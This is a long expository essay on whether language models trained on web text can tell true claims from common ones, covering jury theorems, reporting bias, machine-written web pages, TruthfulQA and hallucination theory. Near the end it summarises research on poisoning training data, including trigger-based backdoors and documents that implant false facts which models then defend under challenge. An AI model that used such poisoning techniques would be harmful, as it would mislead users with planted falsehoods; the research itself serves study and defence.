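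Arithmetic, logic and computer code are probably the best candidates for anchors within a corpus. A reader who has learned to multiply can work out 17 × 24 in several ways and get 408 each time, while a wrong answer conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. In principle, the reader could use this to measure how often different kinds of page contain arithmetic errors. It is less clear how much those errors would reveal about a page's reliability on other subjects, since a careful accountant may have strange beliefs about medicine. Only experiments can show whether language models use such cues to recognise unreliable text.

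The comparison with the deceived agent would hold only if the false claims in the corpus were evenly spread, undetectable and consistent with one another. If error rates differed between subjects or kinds of page, a reader could use the more reliable text to judge the rest. If false pages had a recognisable style, the reader could learn to discount them. And if the false claims conflicted with each other, the reader could tell that some of them were false.

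Internet text doesn't seem to be like a world of mostly false observations, whatever its overall share of falsehoods. That share varies by topic. Very few people publish fake proofs that there are infinitely many primes, whereas blueprints for a commercial fusion power plant are bound to be speculative or fictional.

Falsehood might be fairly harmless if it were completely consistent. If every page ever written swapped the words "hot" and "cold", a reader of only those pages would learn that people boil water by making it very cold. The reader would predict the text perfectly, and someone could correct the whole mistake by pointing out the swap. An isolated error that every source shares, such as the wrong date for a minor medieval battle, is harder to correct because even an agent that could act in the world might never discover it.

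False text is also not the only cause of false answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, argues that training objectives would lead models to produce errors even if the corpus contained no errors.

### When a model takes its own words as evidence

The unreliable reports discussed so far came from other people, but a model also generates its own. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how a model can wrongly treat these as evidence about the world.

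Ortega and colleagues imagine two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But suppose the model has to choose a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 50% and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has picked the prize. They call this self-delusion.

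The model's mistake is to update on its own action as if an expert who knew where the prize was had chosen it. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the model computes P(θ | a), which is 1 for the box it picked. It should compute P(θ | do(a)), where "do" means the model chose the action itself without knowing θ. This probability is still 50%, and the model should learn the prize's location only by opening the box.

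A model that mistakes its own actions for the expert's can be misled even when it sees their results. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts with no idea which arm is best and chooses arm 3. If it treats this as the expert's choice, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being best rises from 20% to 60%. If the arm then fails to pay out, the probability falls only to 33%, so the imitator is more confident in arm 3 than it was before trying it. Without the mistake, the probability would have dropped from 20% to about 8%.

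In three simulated runs of twenty rounds, two of the imitators that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm. One chose arm 3 in nineteen of the twenty rounds, although it earned only five payouts in the whole run. When the imitators treated their past choices as interventions, all three were mostly choosing the best arm by the end.

For a language model, the actions are the words it writes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer corrects it, saying the menu is tacos, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it goes back to cheeseburgers. Its earlier statement is part of the text it is continuing, and it treats that statement as if someone who knew the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the situation clear, and large when the text is ambiguous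 and the model can't collect more information.

A model that only predicts other people's words never makes this mistake, so learning from text is not itself the problem. The mistake arises when the same model starts to write. More recorded text would not solve it, because if the learner chooses a different action from the one in the record, the record doesn't show what would have happened next or what the expert would then have done. Ortega and colleagues could remove the mistake by having an expert respond to the learner's own actions during training, but that is online learning, and they left the offline version as an open problem.

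They also consider what happens if developers train a model again on a corpus that includes its own output. In the extreme case, they write, the model would only confirm its own biases. In the calculation with ten sources, this is like counting copies of one page as independent reports.

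## Do claims that appear more often online tend to be true?

The argument for a dead end depends on true claims not appearing more often than false ones. If true claims were usually more common, a model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would usually favour the truth, even without an anchor. Whether they are more common depends on how people write and copy text online, not on how language models work.

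Knowing how much of the internet is false is not enough to work out how often the most common answer to a question is right. A small web might answer 100 questions, with ten pages giving the right answer to each of the first 99 and 1,000 pages repeating the same mistake on the last. About half of the statements on this web are false, but the most common answer is right for 99 of the 100 questions. If every question instead had 49 pages with the right answer and 51 with the same wrong one, about half of the statements would still be false, but the most common answer would always be wrong.

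A page that merely copies a claim from another page gives the reader no new reason to believe it.

### Why the truth can come out ahead

The right answer can be the most common one even when most pages are wrong, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If 30% of pages give the right answer, a wrong answer is more common only if more than 43% of the mistaken pages give it. That is unlikely when people misremember the year of a battle, since they will probably choose many different years.

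List and Goodin proved in 2001 that, with enough sources, the right answer is almost certain to be the most common one if the sources choose independently, with the same probabilities, and each is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes the result. It can take many sources when one error is popular. If each page has a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 25% chance of giving the most popular error, the right answer is the most common in about 73% of samples of 100 pages and about 98% of samples of 1,000.

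For questions with only two answers, the result goes back to the French mathematician Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that jurors decide independently and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises towards 1 as the jury grows. With 101 independent sources that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. On average about 61 of them are right, so the majority is wrong only when unusually many sources are wrong at once. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

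In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme give an example in which the true claim appears more often. They used KNEXT, a program that extracts general statements from books, news, Wikipedia and blogs. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may come from fantasy or from denials that KNEXT misread, so the figures don't show how many authors were wrong.

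An earlier evaluation of the program was less encouraging. Judges rated 480 of its statements and found those it had extracted only once less acceptable than the rest. Among the rest, more repetitions made almost no difference. A second appearance may help mainly by making it less likely that the statement came from an unusual sentence or a misreading.

### Copies and shared causes

The jury theorem's weak point is its assumption that sources are independent. If the 101 sources repeat five independent originals in roughly equal numbers, most of the sources are right when at least three of the originals are, which happens about 68% of the time rather than 98%. If more than half of the sources repeat a single original, the figure falls to 60%, and counting all 101 is no more reliable than reading that original.

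Sources can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people's judgements may not be independent even if nobody influenced anybody else, since they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same method. In the early 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few accepted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's evidence that a bacterium was involved. Asking another thousand doctors would not have helped much, because they had read the same textbooks.

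When authors share a cause of error, adding more of them improves the majority's accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose that on 90% of questions the available evidence supports the correct answer, and each author is right 80% of the time. On the other 10% the evidence is misleading, and each author is right only 20% of the time. Each author is then right on 74% of questions overall. If their errors were independent, the majority of 101 such authors would almost always be right. But because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions, it is right on only about 90% of questions overall, even with a million authors.

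A more realistic version of the theorem assumes that authors are competent more often than not, but allows for questions that most of them get wrong. In this version, a larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but it can't be more reliable than the evidence its members share.

### A test on stock prices and flight times

*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) measured how often the most common answer online was right. In 2011, the researchers collected data on 1,000 stocks from 55 websites and on 1,200 flights from 38 websites. They chose these subjects because they expected the data to be fairly clean, since mistakes can cost people money or make them miss a plane. They compared 16 figures for stocks, such as the closing price and the dividend, and the gates and the scheduled and actual times for flights. They counted small differences as agreement,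 such as times within ten minutes of each other.

| Measure | Stocks | Flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy of a website | 86% | 80% |
| Commonest answer correct | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Commonest answer correct, counting each group of copying sites once | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of a leading website | 94% (Google Finance) | 98% (Orbitz) |

The most common answer was right more often than the average website, as Condorcet's reasoning would suggest. But it was less accurate than Google Finance on stocks and Orbitz on flights, although each of these sites covered only part of the data. A reader who already knew which site to trust would have done better using that site than choosing the most common answer.

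Accuracy also depended on how many of the websites agreed. The most common figure for a stock was right 98% of the time when more than half of the websites gave it, but 43% of the time when only about a tenth did.

Agreement was a worse guide for flights because websites copied each other's mistakes. Sixteen of the 38 flight sites belonged to groups that appeared to share data, and one group of four sites was right only 53% of the time. When 50% to 60% of the sites gave the leading answer, it was right only half the time. Counting each group once nearly halved the vote's errors.

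The stock result is a little circular. Li and colleagues had no independent record of the true figures, so they took the majority answer of five well-known financial websites as the truth. The test therefore partly measures whether a large group of websites agrees with a small one. They used a better standard for flights, the airlines' own data on 100 of them.

Some of the disagreements came from different definitions rather than different facts. In a sample of conflicts, Li and colleagues found that some flight sites gave the landing time as the arrival time, while most gave the time at the gate. Other disagreements came from old data. One stock site had stopped updating five weeks earlier and was right on only 6% of items, though many of its figures had presumably been correct once.

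More elaborate methods did better than a simple vote, finding the right value for 96% of items on average. Most of them weight websites by their estimated reliability, and some also discount copies. But Li and colleagues warn that bad estimates of reliability or copying can make the results worse.

Frequency should be a relatively good guide to truth here, because every question has a definite answer, many sites get their data from someone in a position to know, and customers complain about mistakes. Even so, the most common answer was wrong on roughly one item in ten. The error rate could easily be much higher for claims about diet or politics.

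### How a false claim becomes common

People judge a claim truer if they have heard it before, whether or not it is true, so they don't seem to discount repetition as a careful reader should. Zhang and Schwarz, in *Truth from familiar turns of phrase*, cite a 2010 meta-analysis that put the average effect at 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical spread in people's judgements. In one experiment they describe, people who had read that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open became more likely to accept even the contradictory claim that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. In another, repeated warnings that a claim was false made people more likely to believe it later.

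Zhang and Schwarz found that familiar wording can have a similar effect on claims people have never heard. In about six billion words of online news and magazines, "more than" tends to precede larger numbers than "less than" does. They asked 329 people to judge statements, for example that more than 80% of the solar system's mass is gas. Each number was the median guess of an earlier group, so about half of the participants should have accepted "more than" and half "less than". Instead, they more often accepted the combinations that are common in print. The effect remained in another experiment where participants knew the number was arbitrary, so they can't just have been assuming that the author had a good reason for choosing it.

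Readers like these also write web pages, so a claim can become common partly because it is already common. In an extreme case, every new author copies the claim from an existing page chosen at random. If the web starts with one true page and one false page, every final split between true and false pages is equally likely. If it starts with three true pages and two false ones, the true claim ends up on most pages only about 69% of the time, even if millions of pages follow. The outcome depends largely on the early pages, and the later copies add no evidence about which claim is true.

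Copying is rarely random, since people prefer to share what they find interesting. Suppose 100 people post a true story and another 100 post a false version of it. If each true post leads to 0.9 further posts on average and each false one to 0.95, the true story ends up with about 1,000 posts and the false one with about 2,000. A slight advantage at each step, such as a better punchline, is enough to produce this gap. If the true story were more appealing, the same process would favour it, so whether copying favours the truth depends on the subject.

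Someone can also deliberately flood the web with a claim, which is easiest when the question is obscure. If twenty pages discuss a small company's safety record, thirty new ones could change the most common answer, but thirty new pages about the height of Mount Everest would make no noticeable difference. Counting pages doesn't show whether thirty people each found something out or one person published thirty times.

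Old pages remain online when their authors change their minds, so a claim can stay common after even honest and careful authors have abandoned it. Suppose a field published the same wrong answer for fifty years and then corrected it overnight. If its output stayed constant, the right answer would take another fifty years to become as common as the wrong one. If its output doubled every ten years, this would take only about ten years. The same problem arises when facts change. Gordon and Van Durme, writing while Barack Obama was president, pointed out that a great many statements still called George Bush the president. Most of these statements were true when people wrote them, and a reader who looked at the dates would not be misled.

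### When every statement is true but the picture is wrong

Frequency can mislead even if nobody writes anything false. Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a count based on about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. "Was late" was about fifteen times as common as "was on time".

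They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | About 7,300 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because the web pages also cover crashes in other years and countries, but the distortion is large. Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, yet people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

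Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to what people expect of each other in conversation. Someone telling you about a man they met will mention it if he has one leg, but not if he has two. People also write about what they care about, so a report on a forest fire will list the houses it destroyed but probably not the chipmunks it killed. And some facts are so basic that hardly anyone states them, such as the fact that a solid object can't be in two places at once.

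It is therefore a mistake to treat a rare claim as doubtful. KNEXT extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times, though both are true. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it only had information about famous people from that period.

Reporting bias is mainly a problem for questions about what is normal or how often something happens. It is much less of a problem for a question like which planet is largest, because the pages that discuss it usually state the answer. Text also conveys some of the missing information indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A reader can learn a good deal from sentences like these, but counting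 explicit claims would miss it.

### Machine-written pages

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. The researchers ran two detectors of machine-written text on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by testing them on pages from before 2022, when very little machine-written text existed.

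The share may be higher among new pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that models had written or helped write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. Their sample contained only English text, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. The share seems to be much lower in American newspapers. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from summer 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9%.

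A machine-written page isn't necessarily false. Dolezal and colleagues also checked factual statements from their sample and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false statements. About three quarters of the Americans they surveyed had expected such a link. But as The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out, the check covered only a small part of the sample and only clearly refutable claims. An AI model also decided which statements were checkable. The result is some evidence against a large increase in plain falsehoods, but not against an increase in vague or unverifiable ones.

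The bigger concern with judging claims by how often they appear is that the pages may not be independent. A page written by a language model mostly reworks the text the model was trained on, unless the person who prompted it supplied something new. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other pages. That fits the concern, but it doesn't show that the pages contain the same factual mistakes, since they could just cover similar topics.

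If they did make the same mistakes, the effect on a vote could be large. Suppose that 24 of Condorcet's 101 sources repeat the answer of one model, and that the model and each of the 77 other, independent sources are right 60% of the time. The majority is then right only about 66% of the time, because when the model is wrong, at least 51 of the 77 have to be right to outvote it. Even if the model were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 92% of the time, less than the 96% for the 77 alone. Counting the 24 pages as one would be much better. Real pages come from several models, and people edit them, so the actual effect is probably much smaller.

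Machine-written text is also less common on well-linked websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. On the highest-ranked sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked ones, such as the websites of small businesses. A reader who gave more weight to well-linked sites would therefore see less machine-written text, although a site can attract many links without being accurate.

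### Where frequency is a good guide

On many ordinary questions, true claims probably do stand out by frequency, so the premise that they don't looks too strong as a general claim about the web. Frequency should be most reliable where many people have checked the answer themselves, where mistakes differ from one another, and where someone who gets it wrong soon finds out. Simple arithmetic, the locations of large cities, the spelling of common words and the basic commands of popular software fit this description fairly well. The stock and flight data do too, except that the websites often copied each other.

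How often a claim appears online is a poor guide to whether it is true when the wrong answer makes a better story, when somebody profits from the error, or when almost everything written on the question goes back to a few original sources. It is also unreliable for recent changes, for how common things are, and for research questions on which experts themselves may be mistaken.

Within a single subject, common claims are often more reliable on some questions than on others. In medicine, the most common answer to which bone is the femur is almost certainly right, but the most common answer to which foods prevent cancer may not be. In history, web pages are more reliable about when a famous king died than about his last words, because people remember a witty invention more easily than what he actually said.

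It is much harder to say how often the most common answer online is true. Li and colleagues compared the most common answer with the truth, but only for stocks and flights. Dolezal and colleagues sampled the web much more broadly, but they measured the rate of false statements, which can be the same whether the most common answer is nearly always right or always wrong. A direct test would take a random sample of the questions people ask, find the most common answer to each online, and have experts check those answers without knowing how common they were.

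## When a corpus contradicts itself, which answer does a model learn?

A model that matched its corpus exactly would repeat each false claim about as often as people do. Real models only approximate their corpora, so they could give the true answer more or less often than people do. Researchers have measured this in large models trained on web text and in small ones trained on corpora with planted errors. Early results suggested that models give the true answer less often.

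### Questions that invite a common mistake

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested language models on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. The paper calls this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that a model gives because that answer is likely in its training text.

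The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access and about two minutes per question did so for 94%. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as true because it asserts nothing false. 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

The largest models were generally the least truthful. These are the results for GPT-3:

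| Model | True | True and informative | False and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 21.4% | 41.9% |

Much of the small models' truthfulness came from evasive answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Larger models gave more definite answers, and most of the additional definite answers were false. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers increased truthfulness mainly by making the model decline to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only about three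 percentage points.

The scores are low partly because of how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. The 58% therefore doesn't show how often a model is right on ordinary questions.

The selection doesn't seem to explain why larger models did worse, though. The same happened in the GPT-Neo/J family, which Lin and colleagues hadn't used to choose the questions. When they changed a few words in each question so that it no longer touched on a misconception, larger models did better than smaller ones. The prompts also began with ordinary trivia questions, so the models weren't just continuing text by a conspiracy theorist. This is fairly good evidence of locked-in error in the base models of the time.

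Several models released soon afterwards did better. WebGPT could search the web, and InstructGPT had learned from people's preferences. Anthropic had trained a model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Gopher differed mainly in its pre-training corpus, which its developers had filtered more heavily for scientific sources. WebGPT did best but still scored well below the person.

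On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Gopher, InstructGPT and Anthropic models improved with size again, though slowly. Without the additional training, Anthropic's model still scored worse as its size increased, so in that case pre-training a larger model was not enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise reports that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models copy from their corpora. Scores from recent models would be harder to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have been trained on them.

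More pre-training doesn't reliably help a model distinguish what is true from what sounds true either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this by giving a model examples of obviously true and false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then has to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had learned only to recognise what sounds true would do badly on these. Performance went up and down during pre-training instead of steadily improving.

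### Scattered errors and consistent errors

TruthfulQA doesn't show how often the right and wrong answers appeared in each model's corpus, so it can't separate a preference for falsehood from a tendency to match frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, controlled for frequency by training models of four sizes from scratch on a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a corrupted one.

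The choice of measure matters a lot here. Suppose a wrong solution can take any of twelve forms, which was about the average. A model that only matched frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The right solution would be far more likely than any particular wrong one, even though the model had no bias toward the truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the right solution with all the wrong ones that the error-generating program could have produced, taken together. On this measure, a model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%.

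| Parameters | Right solution's share against random errors | Right solution's share against one false rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the right solution over random errors. The 59.0% would have been 77.6% if Krestnikov had compared the right solution only with the one wrong solution in the corpus. If two kinds of answer are equally common and a model gives them probabilities of 59% and 41%, its loss is only about 0.02 bits above the minimum, so training does little to discourage a preference of this size.

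The smaller models scored well below 50%, but this doesn't mean they preferred errors, because small models also give some probability to wrong solutions that never occur in the corpus. On a related test, a model of 3.5 million parameters scored only 64% even when its corpus contained no errors. The size at which the preference for right answers appears also varies with the corpus. In a second corpus, where each text had either a right or a wrong solution, the right one already reached 57.6% at 12 million parameters, and 59.4% at 86 million.

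The preference disappeared when the errors all followed the same rule. One false rule was to expand a(b + c) as ab + c instead of ab + ac. Models trained on such errors gave the right solution slightly less than 50% at every model size, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. For solutions of equal length, the figures were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

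When the false rule was more common than the true one, the model followed it. In corpora where 60% of the solutions were false, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, it did so in 90% of pairs. Errors had much less effect when they differed from one another. When each problem appeared with one right solution and four different errors, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the right solution 36% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

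Krestnikov found the same lack of preference in models trained on Wikipedia text. When half of the text consistently had "Japan" in place of "France" and "Tokyo" in place of "Paris", the models did not favour the original version.

People's scattered mistakes about the year of a battle resemble the random errors, while the popular claim about folding paper resembles the single false rule. A modest preference for the truth might therefore help a model learn the correct year but not reject the claim about paper.

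### Is the truth easier to compress?

The title of Krestnikov's paper refers to a possible explanation, which is compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, since likely text needs fewer bits to store. The rules of arithmetic are short and give the right answer to every problem. Random errors follow no such rule, so a learner would have to remember each one separately. With twelve possible errors per problem, remembering which one occurred takes about 3.6 bits, or about 18,000 bits for 5,000 problems. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so a learner that preferred short descriptions would have no reason to choose between them.

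The explanation failed two more detailed tests. In the first, the corpus had up to ten false rules, with one picked at random for each problem. More rules should have made the errors harder to compress and so raised the right solution's share, but it fell from 47.9% with one rule to 38.7% with ten. In the second, a single false rule contained a table of between 1 and 64 numbers. Longer tables should also have raised the right answer's share, but at 86 million parameters it fell from 55.6% with one number to 51.3% with 64.

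Krestnikov withdrew the earlier claim that longer false rules are at a greater disadvantage, and now treats compression as the idea behind the experiments, not as a mechanism that the experiments established.

What seems to matter more is whether the model can learn which error comes next. Krestnikov tested this with models of 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, always comparing the right answer with the same set of about 17 wrong ones. These are the results for a model of 474 million:

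| How the corpus picked the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a pattern that the model never learned | 54.8% |
| By the sum of two digits in the problem | 49.2% |
| By one digit in the problem | 43.4% |

The right answer became less probable as the pattern became easier to learn, but it was still more probable than the wrong answer that the pattern produced. When only those two answers were compared, the right one got about 65% of the probability. Some of the probability that the right answer lost went to other wrong answers, perhaps because the model had become more uncertain about the arithmetic. The problems also differed between corpora, which could account for some of the gap between them.

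The finding about consistent rules also has an exception. The false rule with a single number in its table was as consistent as the others, yet models still favored the right answer at every size. That rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the difference.

All these models are tiny by current standards, and the clearest results come from mathematics, where a short rule produces every true answer, unlike facts such as the dates of medieval battles, which no short rule can produce. The experiments support the premise that the training loss does not inherently favor true statements, but they also show that random errors do less harm than you would expect from how many there are.

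### Facts that appear only a few times

A model can also fail to give the true answer because it has hardly learned it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in several corpora that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000.

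These counts overstate how often the corpus gave the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of the documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. If ten documents were counted for a question, only about three might state the fact.

People given the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether having fewer relevant documents makes a model less accurate. They chose questions about facts of varying rarity, deleted every document they had counted as relevant, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus.

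Accuracy on the rare questions improved only slowly as models grew. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on them. That estimate assumes that nothing else about training improves, so it is weak evidence of what later models can do. They also doubted that more web text would help much, because facts that were poorly covered in one corpus tended to be poorly covered in the others they compared. Letting a model look up relevant documents was more promising.

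Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that supported the right answer, but not those that supported wrong ones. Still, their results suggest another problem when a misconception appears on 10,000 pages and the correction on ten: the model may barely learn the correction. If so, a prompt that asks for a careful answer may not help.

### Why a model trained only on true statements can make false ones

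A model can say false things even if its corpus contains no errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider an ideal corpus in which every statement is true. They call a model calibrated if its probabilities match how often things occur. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

Suppose the corpus contains many people's birthdays, and 20% of these birthdays appear exactly once. About 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would then be ones the corpus had not mentioned. This follows from a statistical result, going back to Alan Turing, that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share that will be new.

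A calibrated model should also produce unfamiliar birthdays about 20% of the time. But nothing in the corpus shows which unfamiliar birthdays are right, and each person has 364 wrong ones. Nearly all the new birthdays the model writes will therefore be false. In general, Kalai and Vempala prove that

rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms,

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too much probability to the statements it considers likely, scaling that probability down would lower the loss, so training would push it in that direction.

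The argument covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. It doesn't explain why a model would make false statements about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that the title of a published article usually appears in several places, so something else must cause models to invent references.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also relates how often a model writes falsehoods to how well it can tell them from true statements. The model is tested on a collection of statements, half true and half random falsehoods, and counts as accepting a statement if it assigns that statement a probability above a certain threshold. If the model is calibrated and the possible falsehoods far outnumber the true statements, it writes falsehoods at a rate at least about twice its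 error rate on this test. A model that can only guess which birthdays are right would misjudge half of the statements, so almost every birthday it states would be wrong.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the first of these results with simple word-prediction models trained on true facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the share of false statements could stay below the share of facts seen only once.

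Miao and Kearns also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples could reduce false statements by up to 40%. The repetition made the models overconfident about some true facts, so they were worse calibrated but more often right. This raises doubts about removing duplicates from a corpus, as developers usually do, but they tested repetition only on simple models and on language models during fine-tuning.

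This kind of error is not necessarily a dead end. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that it is inevitable only for base models, because a model can avoid it by admitting when it doesn't know. Such a model would no longer be calibrated to its corpus, where people rarely write "I don't know" in the middle of a biography. Many tests discourage such admissions, since a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure.

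### False documents and implanted facts

A false claim can change what a model says even if it is uncommon on the web. According to *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), most studies of corrupted training data use a planted trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when a prompt contains it. Some of that research, which Krestnikov cites, found that the number of corrupted documents needed to cause the misbehavior was nearly the same for models of different sizes. A larger corpus would then offer little protection, because the effect would depend on the number of false documents rather than their share.

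Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false documents without a trigger. At a dose of 1,000, eight models gave the planted answer to between 95.8% and 100% of direct questions. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the planted choice only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. A model can therefore repeat a false claim almost every time when asked directly without relying on it much in a decision.

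They also trained models on false Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models' answers left out the posts' exaggerated number but still included the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording had this effect even when the number in the training text stayed at 24, so correcting only the figure in a false story may not be enough.

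Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how firmly models hold false facts. They trained models on tens of thousands of documents describing a world in which a false claim was true, using 24 claims of varying plausibility. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F).

The models also applied the claims to related tasks. When Slocum and colleagues asked for smart oven software or safety rules for a commercial bakery, the models tended to use the higher temperature. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

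The models also kept accepting plausible false claims when challenged directly. Slocum and colleagues told them that their recent training had included something false and asked them to reason from first principles, but the models accepted the claims only slightly less often. In debates with another model that pointed out contradictions, they often defended the false claim with details from the training documents.

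Longer reasoning made almost no difference. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. Models rarely reversed a view stated early in their reasoning. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current methods of training models to reason give them little incentive to question firmly held beliefs.

Claims that conflicted with basic knowledge were more fragile. The model given the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also detected many of the implanted facts in the models' internal activity, though not the most plausible ones.

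This is probably the nearest existing test of the origin-of-life challenge, in which someone replaces every page on the subject with subtly wrong theories. One group of claims consisted of plausible-sounding technical falsehoods that conflict with other knowledge on closer inspection, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Models generally kept these claims under pressure. That supports the sceptics' prediction and weakens the hope that a model would detect when a false theory conflicts with the untouched chemistry pages.

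The test differs from the challenge in two ways that should have opposite effects. Slocum and colleagues' models had already been trained on ordinary web text before they were trained on the false documents, whereas a model in the challenge would never have seen the true theories and should adopt the false ones even more readily. But the false documents were also concentrated late in training, which may have given them more influence than they would have had if scattered through a whole corpus.

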